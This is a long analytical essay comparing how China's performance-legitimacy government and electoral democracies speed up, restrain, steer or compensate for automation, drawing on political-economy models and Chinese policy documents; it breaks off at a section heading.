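# Automation policy in growth-based governments and in electoral democracies

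## What performance legitimacy is and what is being compared

Automation policy covers all public measures that speed up, slow down or steer the replacement of labour by machines or software, or that compensate those who lose by it. Examples include a tax break for factory robots and a retraining grant for a welder whose job a robot has taken. Almost every industrial country has some such policy, but governments answer for the results in different ways. In an electoral democracy, people who lose their jobs can help to vote the government out. China's Communist Party holds power without competitive elections, and its leaders justify their rule largely by rising living standards, so mass unemployment would undercut that justification. It is hard to establish whether this difference leads the two kinds of government to introduce machines at different speeds and leave the losses with different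 people, as it might, partly because the political difference is less clear-cut than it first appears, and partly because China and the rich democracies differ in so many other ways.

### Results and mandates

A regime (the whole system of rule, not just the people in office) is legitimate when those who live under it think it has a right to rule. The political scientist Elizabeth Perry explains in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?* that citizens of a legitimate regime may dislike its current policies and leaders but still feel morally obliged to accept their authority. The sociologist Max Weber named three sources of legitimacy: custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and acceptance of impersonal laws and procedures. Elected governments draw on the third. They won under rules that the losers also accept, and those rules let voters remove them, which is called electoral accountability.

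Performance legitimacy is a government's claim to rule based on results such as growth, jobs and order, rather than on winning competitive elections. It is not one of Max Weber's types of legitimate authority. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington used the idea to explain why at least 30 countries turned to democracy between 1974 and 1990. *Democracy's Third Wave* (Huntington 1991) argues that most of the world had accepted democratic values by then, so authoritarian rulers had little besides their record to justify their rule, and economic or sometimes military failure undermined that justification. Huntington also counted the economic growth of the 1960s among the causes, because it had raised living standards, spread education and enlarged the urban middle class. A section heading in *The Third Wave*, the book that grew from the same lectures, uses the term "performance dilemma"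 for this problem, in which both failure and success can weaken authoritarian rule.

Elected governments also need results, but when they fail to deliver, voters can replace them without replacing the democratic system. Huntington uses Spain as his example in *The Third Wave*. In the last years of Franco's dictatorship, unemployment averaged about 3 percent and growth about 7 percent. In the first years of democracy, unemployment climbed to 20 percent and growth fell below 2 percent. Even so, the share of Spaniards who called democracy the best system for their country rose from 77 percent in 1978 to 85 percent in 1983, with a dip to 69 percent in 1980. Voters angry about the economy replaced the government in 1982, electing Felipe González's Socialists.

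A ruling party that is itself the regime has no such outlet, but this does not necessarily make it more careful with jobs. An elected leader risks losing office every few years, a moderate loss, while a ruling party risks a catastrophic loss that seldom happens. The concept of legitimacy alone is not enough to determine which risk produces more caution. The party also promises both growth and employment, and automation can bring these into conflict by raising growth while cutting employment.

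### Zhao on China

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao developed the idea of performance legitimacy for the case of China. In *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026), Zhao separates three ideal types: ideological legitimacy, which comes from values the state upholds; procedural legitimacy, which comes from recognised processes such as regular competitive elections; and performance legitimacy, which comes from the state's capacity to provide public goods. In an earlier Chinese-language version of the argument, *合法性的政治* (2017), Zhao holds that a shared ideology gives a state great capacity but also a greater chance of leading the country badly astray. Procedural legitimacy makes politics orderly, but even a terrible decision counts as legitimate if it followed the rules. Where legitimacy rests mainly on performance, people treat the state instrumentally, and rulers must keep satisfying a demanding public.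 In a 2009 article, quoted in the student magazine The Politic's essay *Performance Legitimacy*, Zhao called this basis "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises". On this view, breaking those promises immediately causes a political crisis.

Yang and Zhao argue in *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* that Chinese leaders correct the side effects of earlier policies quickly. They have to because their legitimacy depends on performance, and they can because the state has unusual autonomy from society. Applied to automation, this suggests that a growth-based government would push hard for new machines, then change course abruptly once the harm to workers became plain. The weakness of this account is that almost any reversal fits it. Testing it would require knowing beforehand how much harm triggers a correction, and how soon.

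Employment is one of the main results that growth-based governments promise. The Diplomat's 2014 article *China's Delicate Jobs Challenge* reports that President Hu Jintao told George W. Bush that jobs kept him awake at night more than any other issue, and quotes Premier Li Keqiang as saying that stable growth is "mainly for the sake of maintaining employment". Yet in the late 1990s the Chinese Communist Party restructured state-owned industry and made tens of millions of workers redundant. According to the article, the boom soon absorbed them. Performance legitimacy therefore did not prevent mass layoffs in a fast-growing economy. If it protects workers at all, the protection should be clearest when growth is slow and other work is scarce.

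China is now spreading AI under roughly those conditions. In *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026), Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes a "tacit bargain" in which the public puts up with one-party government so long as life keeps getting materially better and there are chances to get ahead. Scanlon argues that this bargain may slow AI adoption in China, contrary to the common American assumption that Beijing can automate as it pleases, but leaves open whether the bargain will have that effect.

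### How far the distinction holds

Many China scholars think this picture gives performance too much weight. Perry objects partly to the word "legitimacy", because approval of good results is support, while Weber wanted to explain why some regimes keep their people's allegiance when results are bad. Perry's objection also concerns what the party itself claims. When Wang Qishan, then China's anti-corruption chief, defended the party's legitimacy before foreign dignitaries in 2015, he appealed to history and the will of the people and did not mention economic performance. The party also tightly controls how others may tell that history. Bruce Gilley and Heike Holbig analysed 168 articles on legitimacy published in China and found that ideology remained a leading strategy for the party's future, alongside institution-building and social justice. Nationalism is another possible source of legitimacy,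 though Zhao considers mass-based nationalism in post-Mao China weakly developed.

Legitimacy of any kind is also only part of what keeps such regimes in place. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) lists two others, repression and co-optation (binding important groups to the regime with posts and favours). A government with those means can survive a good deal of unemployment. Controlling information helps too, because visible failures are what threaten a claim based on results. The Diplomat noted that China's official urban unemployment rate had stayed suspiciously constant for years. A performance-based government may therefore care more about visible job losses than hidden ones, and a comparison that tracks only publicised losses would make it look more protective than it is.

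The distinction also blurs on the democratic side. Fukuyama, Dann and Magaloni argue in *Delivering for Democracy* that popular support for democracy depends on what governments deliver. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy*, a summary from Stanford's research centre CDDRL, reports that their evidence comes from ten data sources covering 650,000 people and shows a strong correlation between economic performance and satisfaction with democracy. In Spain, satisfaction has fallen in crises and recovered in good times since 2005. In Huntington's Spanish example, support for democracy rose during a slump, but support and satisfaction are different measures. A person can be dissatisfied with how democracy is working and still think it the best system. Thomas Carothers and Brendan Hartnett argue in *Beyond Performance* (2025) that dissatisfaction does not explain why democracies decay,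 since some have lasted through weak economies and others have eroded in strong ones. Huntington accepted, however, that a long failure to provide prosperity or order could undermine even democratic governments.

The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas* discusses surveys in which people with traditional values granted their regime more legitimacy in all but two of the countries covered, whether the regime was democratic or authoritarian. Officials who never face an election may still respond to the public. Scanlon cites field experiments in which governments responded to 36 percent of local queries in China and 22 percent in the United States.

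The difference in legitimacy, then, is one of degree. The difference in accountability is sharper, because only voters in the electoral democracies can remove the government. Democracies also have more veto players, meaning courts, second chambers, state governments and others who can block a policy. Veto players can hold up plans to spread automation or to protect workers from it.

### Promoting, restraining, steering, compensating

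Governments can promote, restrain or steer automation, or compensate the people it displaces. They promote it by subsidising machines, funding research or setting adoption targets, and restrain it by capping, delaying or forbidding a use. They steer it by directing machines towards some jobs and away from others. They compensate displaced people with money, training or help with job search, without changing how machines are used. Displacement is the loss of a job or of its tasks because a machine or program now does them.

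A government can do all four at once. In October 2026 the General Office of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and employment that combine them. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the State Council wants to promote AI by implementing "AI Plus", the national programme for spreading it through the economy, more deeply, and to steer it first to sectors with labour shortages or dangerous work. In labour-intensive industries officials are to manage the scope, pace and intensity of its use, a form of restraint. Displaced workers are to get training, job placement and prompt unemployment benefits. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) adds that officials must assess the risk to jobs before they approve high-impact AI projects.

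Ranking countries on a single scale from friendly to hostile towards automation therefore makes little sense. The measures also differ in who pays for them. Restraint costs the treasury little, but employers keep paying for labour that a machine could replace, and customers may pay higher prices. Compensation allows automation to proceed at full speed, but the public budget bears more of the loss. A finance ministry short of money will choose differently from a ministry under pressure to raise productivity, whatever the political system.

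### Deployment speed and cost incidence

Deployment speed is how quickly firms and public bodies put to use a technology that already works. A country can lead in invention and lag in deployment. The usual measure is the share of firms that have adopted the technology. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports, for example, that more than 30 percent of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Calculating speed requires at least two such figures from different dates. This figure also omits the smallest firms and counts a factory that has bought one inspection camera the same as a factory that uses AI throughout. Targets are weaker evidence. According to Scanlon, Beijing aims for 70 percent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but these targets show what officials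 want and may also tempt local officials to overstate adoption.

Cost incidence is how a loss is finally divided among the worker, the family, the employer, the insurance fund and the taxpayer. Suppose a clerk earning 1,000 a month loses the job to software, searches for six months and then finds work at 800 a month. Over the search and the two years after it, the clerk loses 6,000 in missed wages and 4,800 in lower pay, for a total of 10,800. If the employer owes two months' severance, it bears 2,000 of this. If an insurance fund then pays half the old wage for the other four months, it bears another 2,000. The clerk is left with a loss of 6,800, part of which parents or a spouse may cover.

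Most of the clerk's share of the loss comes from the lower wage afterwards, which neither severance nor unemployment insurance offsets. A country could therefore have benefits that look generous and still leave the worker with most of the loss. Any judgment also has to consider who bears the loss together with how fast a country automates. Two countries may automate equally fast, one because dismissal is cheap and workers absorb the loss, the other because the state absorbs enough of it that workers do not resist.

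### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose China turns out to install machines faster than the rich democracies do. The political system might be the reason, but there are at least six other candidates:

- **Wages.** A machine pays for itself sooner when it replaces expensive labour. This should favour adoption in rich countries, so faster adoption at lower Chinese wages would call for some further explanation.
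- **Income.** A poorer country has less tax revenue per person with which to compensate anyone, under any form of government.
- **Ageing.** Scanlon notes that Beijing regards AI as essential to growth partly because the working-age population is shrinking. Ageing democracies have the same motive. Retirements may also hide displacement, though not for everyone: Chinese youth unemployment stood at 16.9 percent in March 2026.
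- **Union rights.** Independent unions can delay machines or bargain over their terms. China does not permit them, and among democracies their strength varies enormously.
- **Welfare.** Long-established insurance schemes shift losses away from workers automatically, without any new decision about AI.
- **Industrial structure.** Car and electronics plants use far more robots than restaurants or hospitals do, so a country with many such plants will look highly automated whoever governs it.

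Analysts can compare countries that are alike in all these respects, or adjust for the differences statistically. This is reasonable for wages or industrial structure, but it can mislead for union rights and welfare, because elections may be part of the reason they exist. Workers who can vote can vote for the right to organise and for unemployment insurance, so holding these constant removes some of the effect of democracy from the estimate. China is also a single case, which is not enough to separate six or seven possible causes. Other growth-based governments, such as those of Singapore, Vietnam and the Gulf states, add cases but have their own peculiarities.

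Different kinds of evidence help with different parts of this problem. Formal models can isolate a single mechanism but cannot establish that it operates in a real country. Policy documents and laws show what a government has committed itself to, and budget figures show whether it funded those commitments, but not what families paid. A court ruling shows who bore the loss in one dispute but provides little information about workers who never sued. Case studies can show whether officials restricted a technology before or after a protest, for instance, but not how common that sequence is.

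Labour-market studies usually compare regions within one country. Because the national political system is the same across those regions, the studies are good at isolating how machines affect workers but cannot measure the effects of elections. Voting data show whether people punish a government for lost jobs, but only where they can vote. Perry warns that limits on free expression make it impossible to know for certain how people under authoritarian rule regard their regime. Cross-country data cover both kinds of government, but any comparison includes all six differences between them. Forecasts of advanced AI concern machines that few employers have yet used, so they can help researchers define the question of who will pay but not answer it.

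## What political and economic models predict

A useful machine raises output, and governments can tax output. In principle, then, any government, whether or not it answers to voters, could let firms automate as fast as they liked, tax the winners, compensate the losers and have money left over. Several economic and political models describe ways this argument can fail. They differ on who resists automation and why, so their predictions differ on how fast it proceeds and who bears the losses.

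### Rulers who fear for their power

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) concludes that resistance to new technology succeeds when it comes from people who hold political power and expect to lose it because of the technology. The paper finds the usual explanation, that somebody loses money, unconvincing because people who lose money but have no political power seldom succeed in blocking a technology. The Luddites, skilled weavers whom mechanisation put out of work, failed to stop the machines. The paper also argues that a group with enough power to block an invention could usually do better by allowing it and taxing the proceeds.

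Their model has a monopolist that makes a manufactured good with an old technology and also controls the government. A rival owns a better technology. The monopolist can pay a cost C to keep the rival out, and then stays in power with probability q. If it lets the rival in, it stays in power with a lower probability r, but while in power it can tax the rival's sales. Staying in power also brings in a tax T from the citizens. In simplified notation, the monopolist blocks the technology when

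(q − r)T + Π − rR > C,

where Π is its profit from the old technology and R is what it could raise by taxing the new one. Suppose T is 10, Π is 2, R is 3 and C is 1. A monopolist that is sure to keep power either way (q = r = 1) gets −1 on the left-hand side and lets the rival in. If admitting the rival cuts its chance of keeping power to 70 percent, the left-hand side rises to 2.9 and the monopolist blocks, even though the new technology would bring in more money than the old.

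Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, while the Russian empire had 501 km and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km. Landed elites governed all four and stood to lose from industry, which would draw labour to the towns, raise wages and lower rents. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that elites in Britain and Germany let industry grow because they expected to stay in power, while those in the Russian and Habsburg empires, who did not expect to stay in power, held it back. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that the Austrian state came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation speculative, and four cases cannot rule out others.

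A later model, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006), replaces the monopolist with a ruler whom citizens can remove at a cost. Citizens do so when they would be better off under a newcomer, even after accounting for that cost. Adopting a new technology makes the ruler more popular because everyone produces more, but it also lowers the cost of removing the ruler. For example, new industries may enrich rival groups, or unrest may break out in regions where the ruler has posted few troops.

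The ruler adopts the technology if the chance of surviving with it, multiplied by the growth in revenue, is at least as large as the chance of surviving without it. Take a technology that raises output by 10 percent and cuts the ruler's built-in advantage over challengers to a third. Putting these invented values into the model's equations gives three outcomes:

- A ruler with no built-in advantage has a 50 percent chance of surviving after adopting the technology and 40 percent after refusing it, and so adopts.
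- A ruler with a moderate advantage has a 65 percent chance after adopting and 85 percent after refusing. Ten percent more revenue does not make up for the difference, and the ruler blocks.
- A deeply entrenched ruler is safe either way, and adopts for the revenue.

Rulers are most likely to block new technology when political competition is moderate. They are also more likely to block it when holding office brings large rents from the old economy, such as income from land. They are less likely to do so when the workforce is well educated or when they face a severe foreign threat, because a backward country is easier to invade. Russia's rulers, for example, dropped their opposition to industry after losing the Crimean War.

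The model's prediction for China depends on how secure the party's leaders are. A party as secure as China's appears to be should adopt new technology quickly, especially if its leaders regard American technology as a threat to national security. A party that is strong but nervous might block it. The model therefore has the same weakness as Yang and Zhao's account of policy reversals, because almost any speed of adoption fits it unless researchers first determine how secure the leaders are.

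A larger problem is that nobody in the 2006 model loses a job. All citizens are alike and all of them gain, so the ruler has to worry about newly rich rivals and rebellious provinces but not about displaced workers. For a party that promises employment, displacement is a separate danger that it cannot remove by keeping control of the firms that profit from AI. The same simplification may also lead the model to overstate how readily democracies adopt automation. In the model, fierce political competition leads to fast adoption because voters agree that they want the technology.

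### Voters with skills to protect

Voters with different skills may disagree about whether to allow a new technology. Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), in *Choosing Not To Grow*, model an economy in which people live for three periods. Anyone who spends the first two periods working with one technology can spend the third managing workers who use it. Managers earn more when more workers are available to them, but a new technology draws young people away to learn it. In every period, a majority decides whether to allow the next technology or tax it prohibitively.

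Managers of old technologies, and people halfway to becoming managers, tend to vote for the tax. Young people vote against it because growth raises their lifetime income. Older workers without special skills tend to side with the young, since young people who study a new technology stop competing with them for jobs. The three age groups are equally large, so a rough count suggests that a ban needs the votes of more than three quarters of the middle-aged and old. If the young group were half as large as each of the others, as it might be in an ageing country, a ban would need more than five eighths of them.

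In the simple economies that Krusell and Ríos-Rull compute in a draft paper, the starting mix of skills determines whether a country ends up with lasting growth or none. The published successor, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*, instead describes a long cycle in which past innovators get new technologies prohibited, and growth resumes only after those innovators leave the economy.

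Both results depend on what voters can choose. In the 1992 model, they can allow a technology or forbid it, but they cannot allow it and compensate the losers. Krusell and Ríos-Rull acknowledge that transfers might fundamentally change the predictions, but leave them out because, they argue, governments cannot fully commit to paying them. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, by Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, lets voters choose transfers. The best policy under majority voting is then to tax capital more heavily than labour in the long run and use the money for a partial basic income, a regular payment to workers. Whether democracies slow automation or compensate the losers may therefore depend on whether voters expect the payments to continue.

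Real democracies also give minorities ways to resist that models of simple majority voting leave out. Krusell and Ríos-Rull mention typesetters in several industrial countries, who had some success in delaying computerised typesetting although they were far from a majority. This case also fits poorly with the political-losers argument, because the typesetters did not govern. They may have had enough power to delay the technology but not enough to claim a share of its profits.

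AI may also divide the generations differently. In the model, senior people lose because a new technology takes their junior staff away. But software that does the junior staff's work could leave senior people better off and young people without a first job, which might reverse how the two groups vote.

The model does not apply directly to China, where no majority votes on technology. The nearest equivalent to that majority would be officials and managers whose careers depend on older industries. Their influence depends on whose support the leadership needs.

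### Whom a ruler has to satisfy

Selectorate theory, as set out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a mass democracy or perhaps the party's members in a one-party state. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group within it whose support keeps the leader in office. Leaders can spend their resources on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private goods, which go only to members of the coalition.

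Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would give every resident a benefit worth $20. With a coalition of 10, the leader can instead pay each member $100, which they prefer. With a coalition of 100, each member would get only $10 in cash, so they would rather have the public good. The two options are worth the same to members when the coalition has 50 people.

Supporters are more loyal when W/S, the ratio of coalition size to selectorate size, is small. A supporter who helps a challenger into office has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. With a coalition of 100 drawn from a selectorate of 200, that chance is one in two. If the selectorate has 10,000 members, it is one in a hundred, so supporters stay loyal even to a leader who spends little on them.

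For automation, this suggests that a government with a small coalition would automate where its supporters profit, protect its supporters' jobs, and leave everyone else to bear their own losses. An elected government, which needs far more supporters, would find it cheaper to provide broad benefits, such as growth or unemployment insurance.

Selectorate theory fits China badly. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, point out that it implies all communist countries should resemble North Korea, with a narrow elite and little improvement in general welfare. They trace the error to two assumptions. The first is that people outside the selectorate hardly matter, although a ruler has to consider that they might revolt. The second is that all members of the selectorate want the same things, so only the size of the coalition matters. They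 argue that reformers in China changed who was in the ruling group without making it much larger. The reformers brought in provincial leaders who gained from reform, and judged local officials largely on growth and foreign investment.

Judging officials on economic growth would encourage them to favour fast automation wherever it raised local output. If Beijing also judged them on jobs, their incentives would change even if the size of the coalition stayed the same.

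Gallagher and Hanson estimate that the state sector laid off over 30 million workers, who were outside the ruling group, between 1997 and 2001. Workers went on strike and demonstrated, but few protests involved more than one workplace, and none spread across regions. The authorities often paid strikers their back wages and overdue pensions but arrested the organisers. The state also expanded unemployment insurance, pensions and a guaranteed minimum income for city residents. Contrary to the original theory, these workers did receive something, but state employees had been a privileged group, and other displaced workers might get less.

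*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) revises the theory to include the threat of revolt. In the revised model, residents rebel only if they expect to gain by it. Public goods make people more content, but some of them, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also make it easier to organise a revolt. Rulers with very small coalitions provide too few public goods for a revolt to succeed, and rulers with large coalitions provide enough that nobody wants to revolt. In one numerical example, the threat affects policy only when the coalition has between 39 and 662 members. Rulers in that range either cut public goods just enough that a revolt would probably fail or raise them just enough that a revolt is no longer worthwhile.

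Cutting public goods becomes more attractive when revenue comes from sources that need few workers, such as oil. In some forecasts, advanced AI becomes another such source. Gallagher and Hanson object that the revised model treats all public goods as one package. China's government provides schools and roads while withholding press freedom. It could likewise offer generous retraining while banning protests about AI.

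### When slowing automation is efficient

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that slowing automation can make the economy work better, which is not why any of these rulers or voters slows it. When a firm automates an occupation in the model, wages in that occupation fall. Workers get only occasional chances to move to another occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining before they start the new work, and permanently lose some of the value of their skills. Their income drops and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but they can do so only up to a limit.

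Firms decide how much to automate by discounting future costs and profits at the market interest rate. Displaced workers who cannot borrow value income during the hard first years after displacement far more than that rate implies. Firms have no reason to take this into account, so they automate too much. A tax on automation can correct this even if the government does not care about inequality. In the basic theory, combining the tax with measures to steer workers between occupations can make displaced workers better off without making anyone worse off.

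Beraja and Zorzi also fit a fuller version of the model to American data. The best policy lengthens the half-life of automation (the time it takes to get halfway to its final level) from 16 to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers whose jobs are automated gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent, compared with 4 percent in an earlier working paper by Beraja and Zorzi, so the case for slowing automation is better established than the size of the benefit.

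Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, use a different model and reach a similar conclusion, recommending temporary taxes of 5–10 percent on automation and trade. Both studies rely on the same earlier estimates of how automation affected routine jobs, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

Taxpayers could bear the loss instead. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the American government would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 in wage supplements to help as much as the tax does. The total would be orders of magnitude more than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a comparable American programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade. Slowing automation instead lowers output, and that loss is spread thinly over everyone else.

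That spread makes it hard to persuade voters to support a slowdown. If automation harms a minority of workers, slowing it down leaves the majority slightly worse off, so an elected government may reject a policy that the model recommends. A Chinese government would not need majority support, but the model gives a ruler no reason to care about workers who suffer without protesting. The figures are also from the United States. Chinese workers who have savings, or relatives who can lend to them, would need a slowdown less.

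The kind of technology matters under either system. Robots and automated cashiers tend to displace people with low or middling pay and little savings. According to Beraja and Zorzi, AI that processes language tends to affect better-paid workers who can borrow more easily, so Beraja and Zorzi's argument for slowing automation is weaker for this kind of AI.

### An illustration: gradual costs and sudden penalties

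The political models also differ on how trouble develops as job losses mount. In an illustration with invented numbers, a government chooses a, the share of jobs that firms automate each year, up to a technical maximum of 10 percent. It gains 0.4a from higher output and loses 5(1 − s)a² in political support, where s is the share of workers' losses that it compensates. Because a is squared, each additional job lost reduces support by more than the one before.

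The net benefit, 0.4a − 5(1 − s)a², is largest where a little more automation adds as much to the cost as to the gain:

0.4 = 10(1 − s)a, so a = 0.04/(1 − s).

The best choice is to automate 4 percent of jobs a year if the government compensates none of the losses (s = 0), and 8 percent if it compensates half of them (s = 0.5).

Compensation therefore allows faster automation, but it does not reduce workers' total loss, because each displaced worker loses half as much while twice as many are displaced. The example also assumes that compensation is free. If it cost the budget 0.2sa, the best rate with half of the losses compensated would be 6 percent.

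If the gradual penalty is replaced by a fixed penalty K that applies only when the automation rate a exceeds 3 percent, the government will choose a rate of at least 3 percent, since there is no penalty up to that limit. Above the limit, the penalty is the same at every rate, so the government does best by going to the maximum of 10 percent. Stopping at the limit is worth 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, and going to the maximum is worth 0.04 − K. The government therefore stops at 3 percent if K is above 0.028 and otherwise goes to 10 percent. A small fall in K, from 0.029 to 0.027, more than triples the automation rate.

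Compensation can have the opposite effect here. Suppose K is 0.025, so the government goes to 10 percent. If better unemployment benefits then raise the limit from 3 to 5 percent, stopping at the limit is worth 0.020 and going to 10 percent is worth 0.015, so the government slows to 5 percent. More effective repression, by contrast, lowers K and may lead the government to go at full speed.

The sudden penalty may fit a ruler who fears unrest, because people's willingness to protest depends on how many others are protesting. A dismissed worker risks arrest and changes nothing by demonstrating alone, but may join once thousands are already on the street. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model has a similar threshold. Residents stay quiet until revolt becomes worthwhile, and the ruler sets policy at exactly that point. But even 30 million layoffs did not set off a revolt in China, so nobody knows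 where the threshold lies or how far compensation and arrests had moved it. A ruler who does not know either might stay well below it, and outside observers could mistake this for ordinary caution.

Elections may be closer to the gradual case. A government can lose the vote of each displaced worker, and perhaps a few more among relatives and neighbours. Although an election is either won or lost, the government does not know in advance how close the result will be, so a few more job losses reduce its chances of re-election only slightly.

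A country's political system only loosely predicts whether penalties are sudden or gradual. A general strike can penalize an elected government suddenly, and complaints can slowly erode a Chinese official's standing. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 model, the risk of removal does not jump under any kind of ruler.

### Predictions that evidence can test

These models seldom include AI or China, so several entries in this table are extrapolations from the models. The entry for Beraja and Zorzi concerns what happens if governments do not intervene.

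| Model | Deployment speed | Who bears the loss | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened rulers (Acemoglu and Robinson) | Fast under secure rulers and under strong political competition, slower in between; a foreign threat speeds it up | Workers without political power | Governments restrict AI to save jobs even where it threatens nobody's hold on power |
| Vested skills (Krusell and Rios-Rull) | Slow in democracies where most voters have threatened skills and no prospect of compensation; no direct prediction for China | Under a ban, the young, through lost growth; otherwise, people with old skills | Restrictions follow the strength of unions or lobbies, whatever skills most voters have |
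| Selectorate theory (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | In China, fast where the ruling coalition profits and slow where its own jobs are at risk; in democracies, fast where the public gains broadly | In China, people outside the coalition; in democracies, more of it falls on the public budget | China compensates outsiders as well as insiders |
| Borrowing limits (Beraja and Zorzi) | Too fast under either system | Displaced workers, mainly in the first years | Displaced workers keep up their spending while they look for new work |
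| Gradual political cost (illustration) | Changes in small steps and rises with compensation | Workers and the budget; more compensation means a smaller loss for each worker but more displaced workers | Small changes in job losses or compensation lead to abrupt changes of policy |
| Sudden penalty (illustration) | Stays at a limit or runs to the maximum, with abrupt switches | Workers, up to the point where unrest would begin | Officials tighten the rules step by step as job losses grow, without any sign of unrest |

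## What China's policy documents require

Chinese policy first promoted automation. President Xi Jinping called for a home-grown "robot revolution" in a 2014 speech, while most official measures to protect workers from AI date from 2025 and 2026. These measures direct officials to watch for job losses and take them into account, but they put few duties on employers and offer displaced workers little money beyond their existing entitlements.

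### Robot subsidies in Guangdong

In 2015 the government made robotics a priority of Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade the country's manufacturing. Firms could get cheap loans, tax relief and other incentives, according to *Is China Ready for Intelligent Automation?*, an overview from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The number of Chinese robot makers rose from 400 in 2014 to more than 800 in 2016, though many were at the lower end of the industry.

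Than (2021), in *Upgrading China Through Automation*, points out that Made in China 2025 did not mention replacing people with machines. Local governments adopted that aim themselves to meet the national goals. Dongguan, a city in Guangdong province, had an initiative called "Robot-Replaces-Man", and the province pledged about 943 billion yuan ($138 billion) to expand its robotics industry and encourage companies to automate. Guangzhou, the provincial capital, aimed to automate four fifths of its workforce by 2020.

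Dongguan reportedly invested nearly 200 million yuan in automation and replaced 200,000 workers with robots. That is about 1,000 yuan ($150) per worker, too little to buy an industrial robot, so either firms paid nearly all of the cost themselves or the number of workers is too high. CSIS gives lower estimates of 71,000 to 86,000 displaced workers for Dongguan's programme, and the Cheung Kong business school attributes many of those job losses to firms that moved inland for cheaper labour.

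Than's article summarises fieldwork by the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei, who interviewed 92 people in several Guangdong cities between 2017 and 2019: local officials, managers of electronics companies, and current and former workers. The officials had to help manufacturers install robots and create a market for Chinese robot makers, and their superiors evaluated them on how widely robots were adopted. Gallagher and Hanson describe a similar incentive for Chinese officials judged on growth and investment.

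Managers told Lei that companies manipulated the system to get subsidies and government contracts. Some firms that had already automated the steps suited to machines installed more robots when subsidies became available, then found that the robots could not keep up when assembling delicate, expensive parts. Phones and similar products also changed so often that engineers had to keep making complicated and costly changes to the production lines. One manager said that "the human body is magic". In public, however, managers exaggerated how productive the robots were, because being classed as "high-tech" gave a company access to government resources.

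The interviews give a reason to distrust counts of installed robots as a measure of deployment speed. A robot that a firm buys for the subsidy and hardly uses would improve an official's record as much as one that does the work of three people. Because the interviews cover only one industry and one province, they cannot show how much subsidy money was wasted.

The officials did not seem concerned about the social effects of automation. They thought of low-skilled workers as migrants who would return home if machines replaced them altogether. Under that assumption, the loss falls on the migrant's family and home village rather than on the city that subsidised the machine. The assumption is convenient for cities because China's household registration system ties many public services to the place where a person is registered. Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, recommends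 changes to this system and to social welfare to prepare for AI in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*

Lei found that workers in their forties were largely indifferent to automation because their children had grown up and they planned to retire to their hometowns. Those in their twenties expected to move into platform work, such as delivery, or to learn to operate robots. Workers in their thirties worried most because they had families to support and needed stable jobs.

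### What the AI Plus targets measure

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), the founding document of AI Plus, likewise promotes AI across science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, which Scanlon describes as adoption across key sectors.

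The targets are loosely worded. In the original Chinese, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) sets them for the penetration rate of "new-generation smart terminals, intelligent agents and other applications". The document's examples of smart terminals elsewhere include connected cars, phones, computers, home devices and wearables, so consumers could do much to meet the 70 percent target by replacing their phones. The target does not specify whether the percentage refers to people, households or firms, so the share of larger manufacturers using AI cannot show how close China is to it.

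Much of AI Plus is encouragement too. The State Council encourages "qualified enterprises" to build AI into their strategy and organisation, but does not order private firms to adopt it. It also promises more fiscal and financial support, government purchasing, long-term capital and more tolerance for failed trials. Firms have their own reason to follow this advice, because replacing labour with machines can raise profits. They don't have that incentive to keep workers whom a machine could replace, so equally mild advice to keep them is likely to have less effect.

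The document deals with the risk to jobs in one sentence, and translators disagree about what it means. In the English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, officials are to strengthen the use of AI in assessing employment risks. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, translates the same phrase in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* as a call to assess the employment risks that AI applications create. Later documents support his reading. In October 2026 the State Council's General Office used the same phrase as the heading for a mechanism that clearly examines how AI projects affect jobs. The rest of the original sentence calls for steering innovation towards areas that create many jobs. Sheehan doubts that this will achieve much, because the profit motive pushes firms to need fewer workers.

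### Protection up to the June 2026 plan

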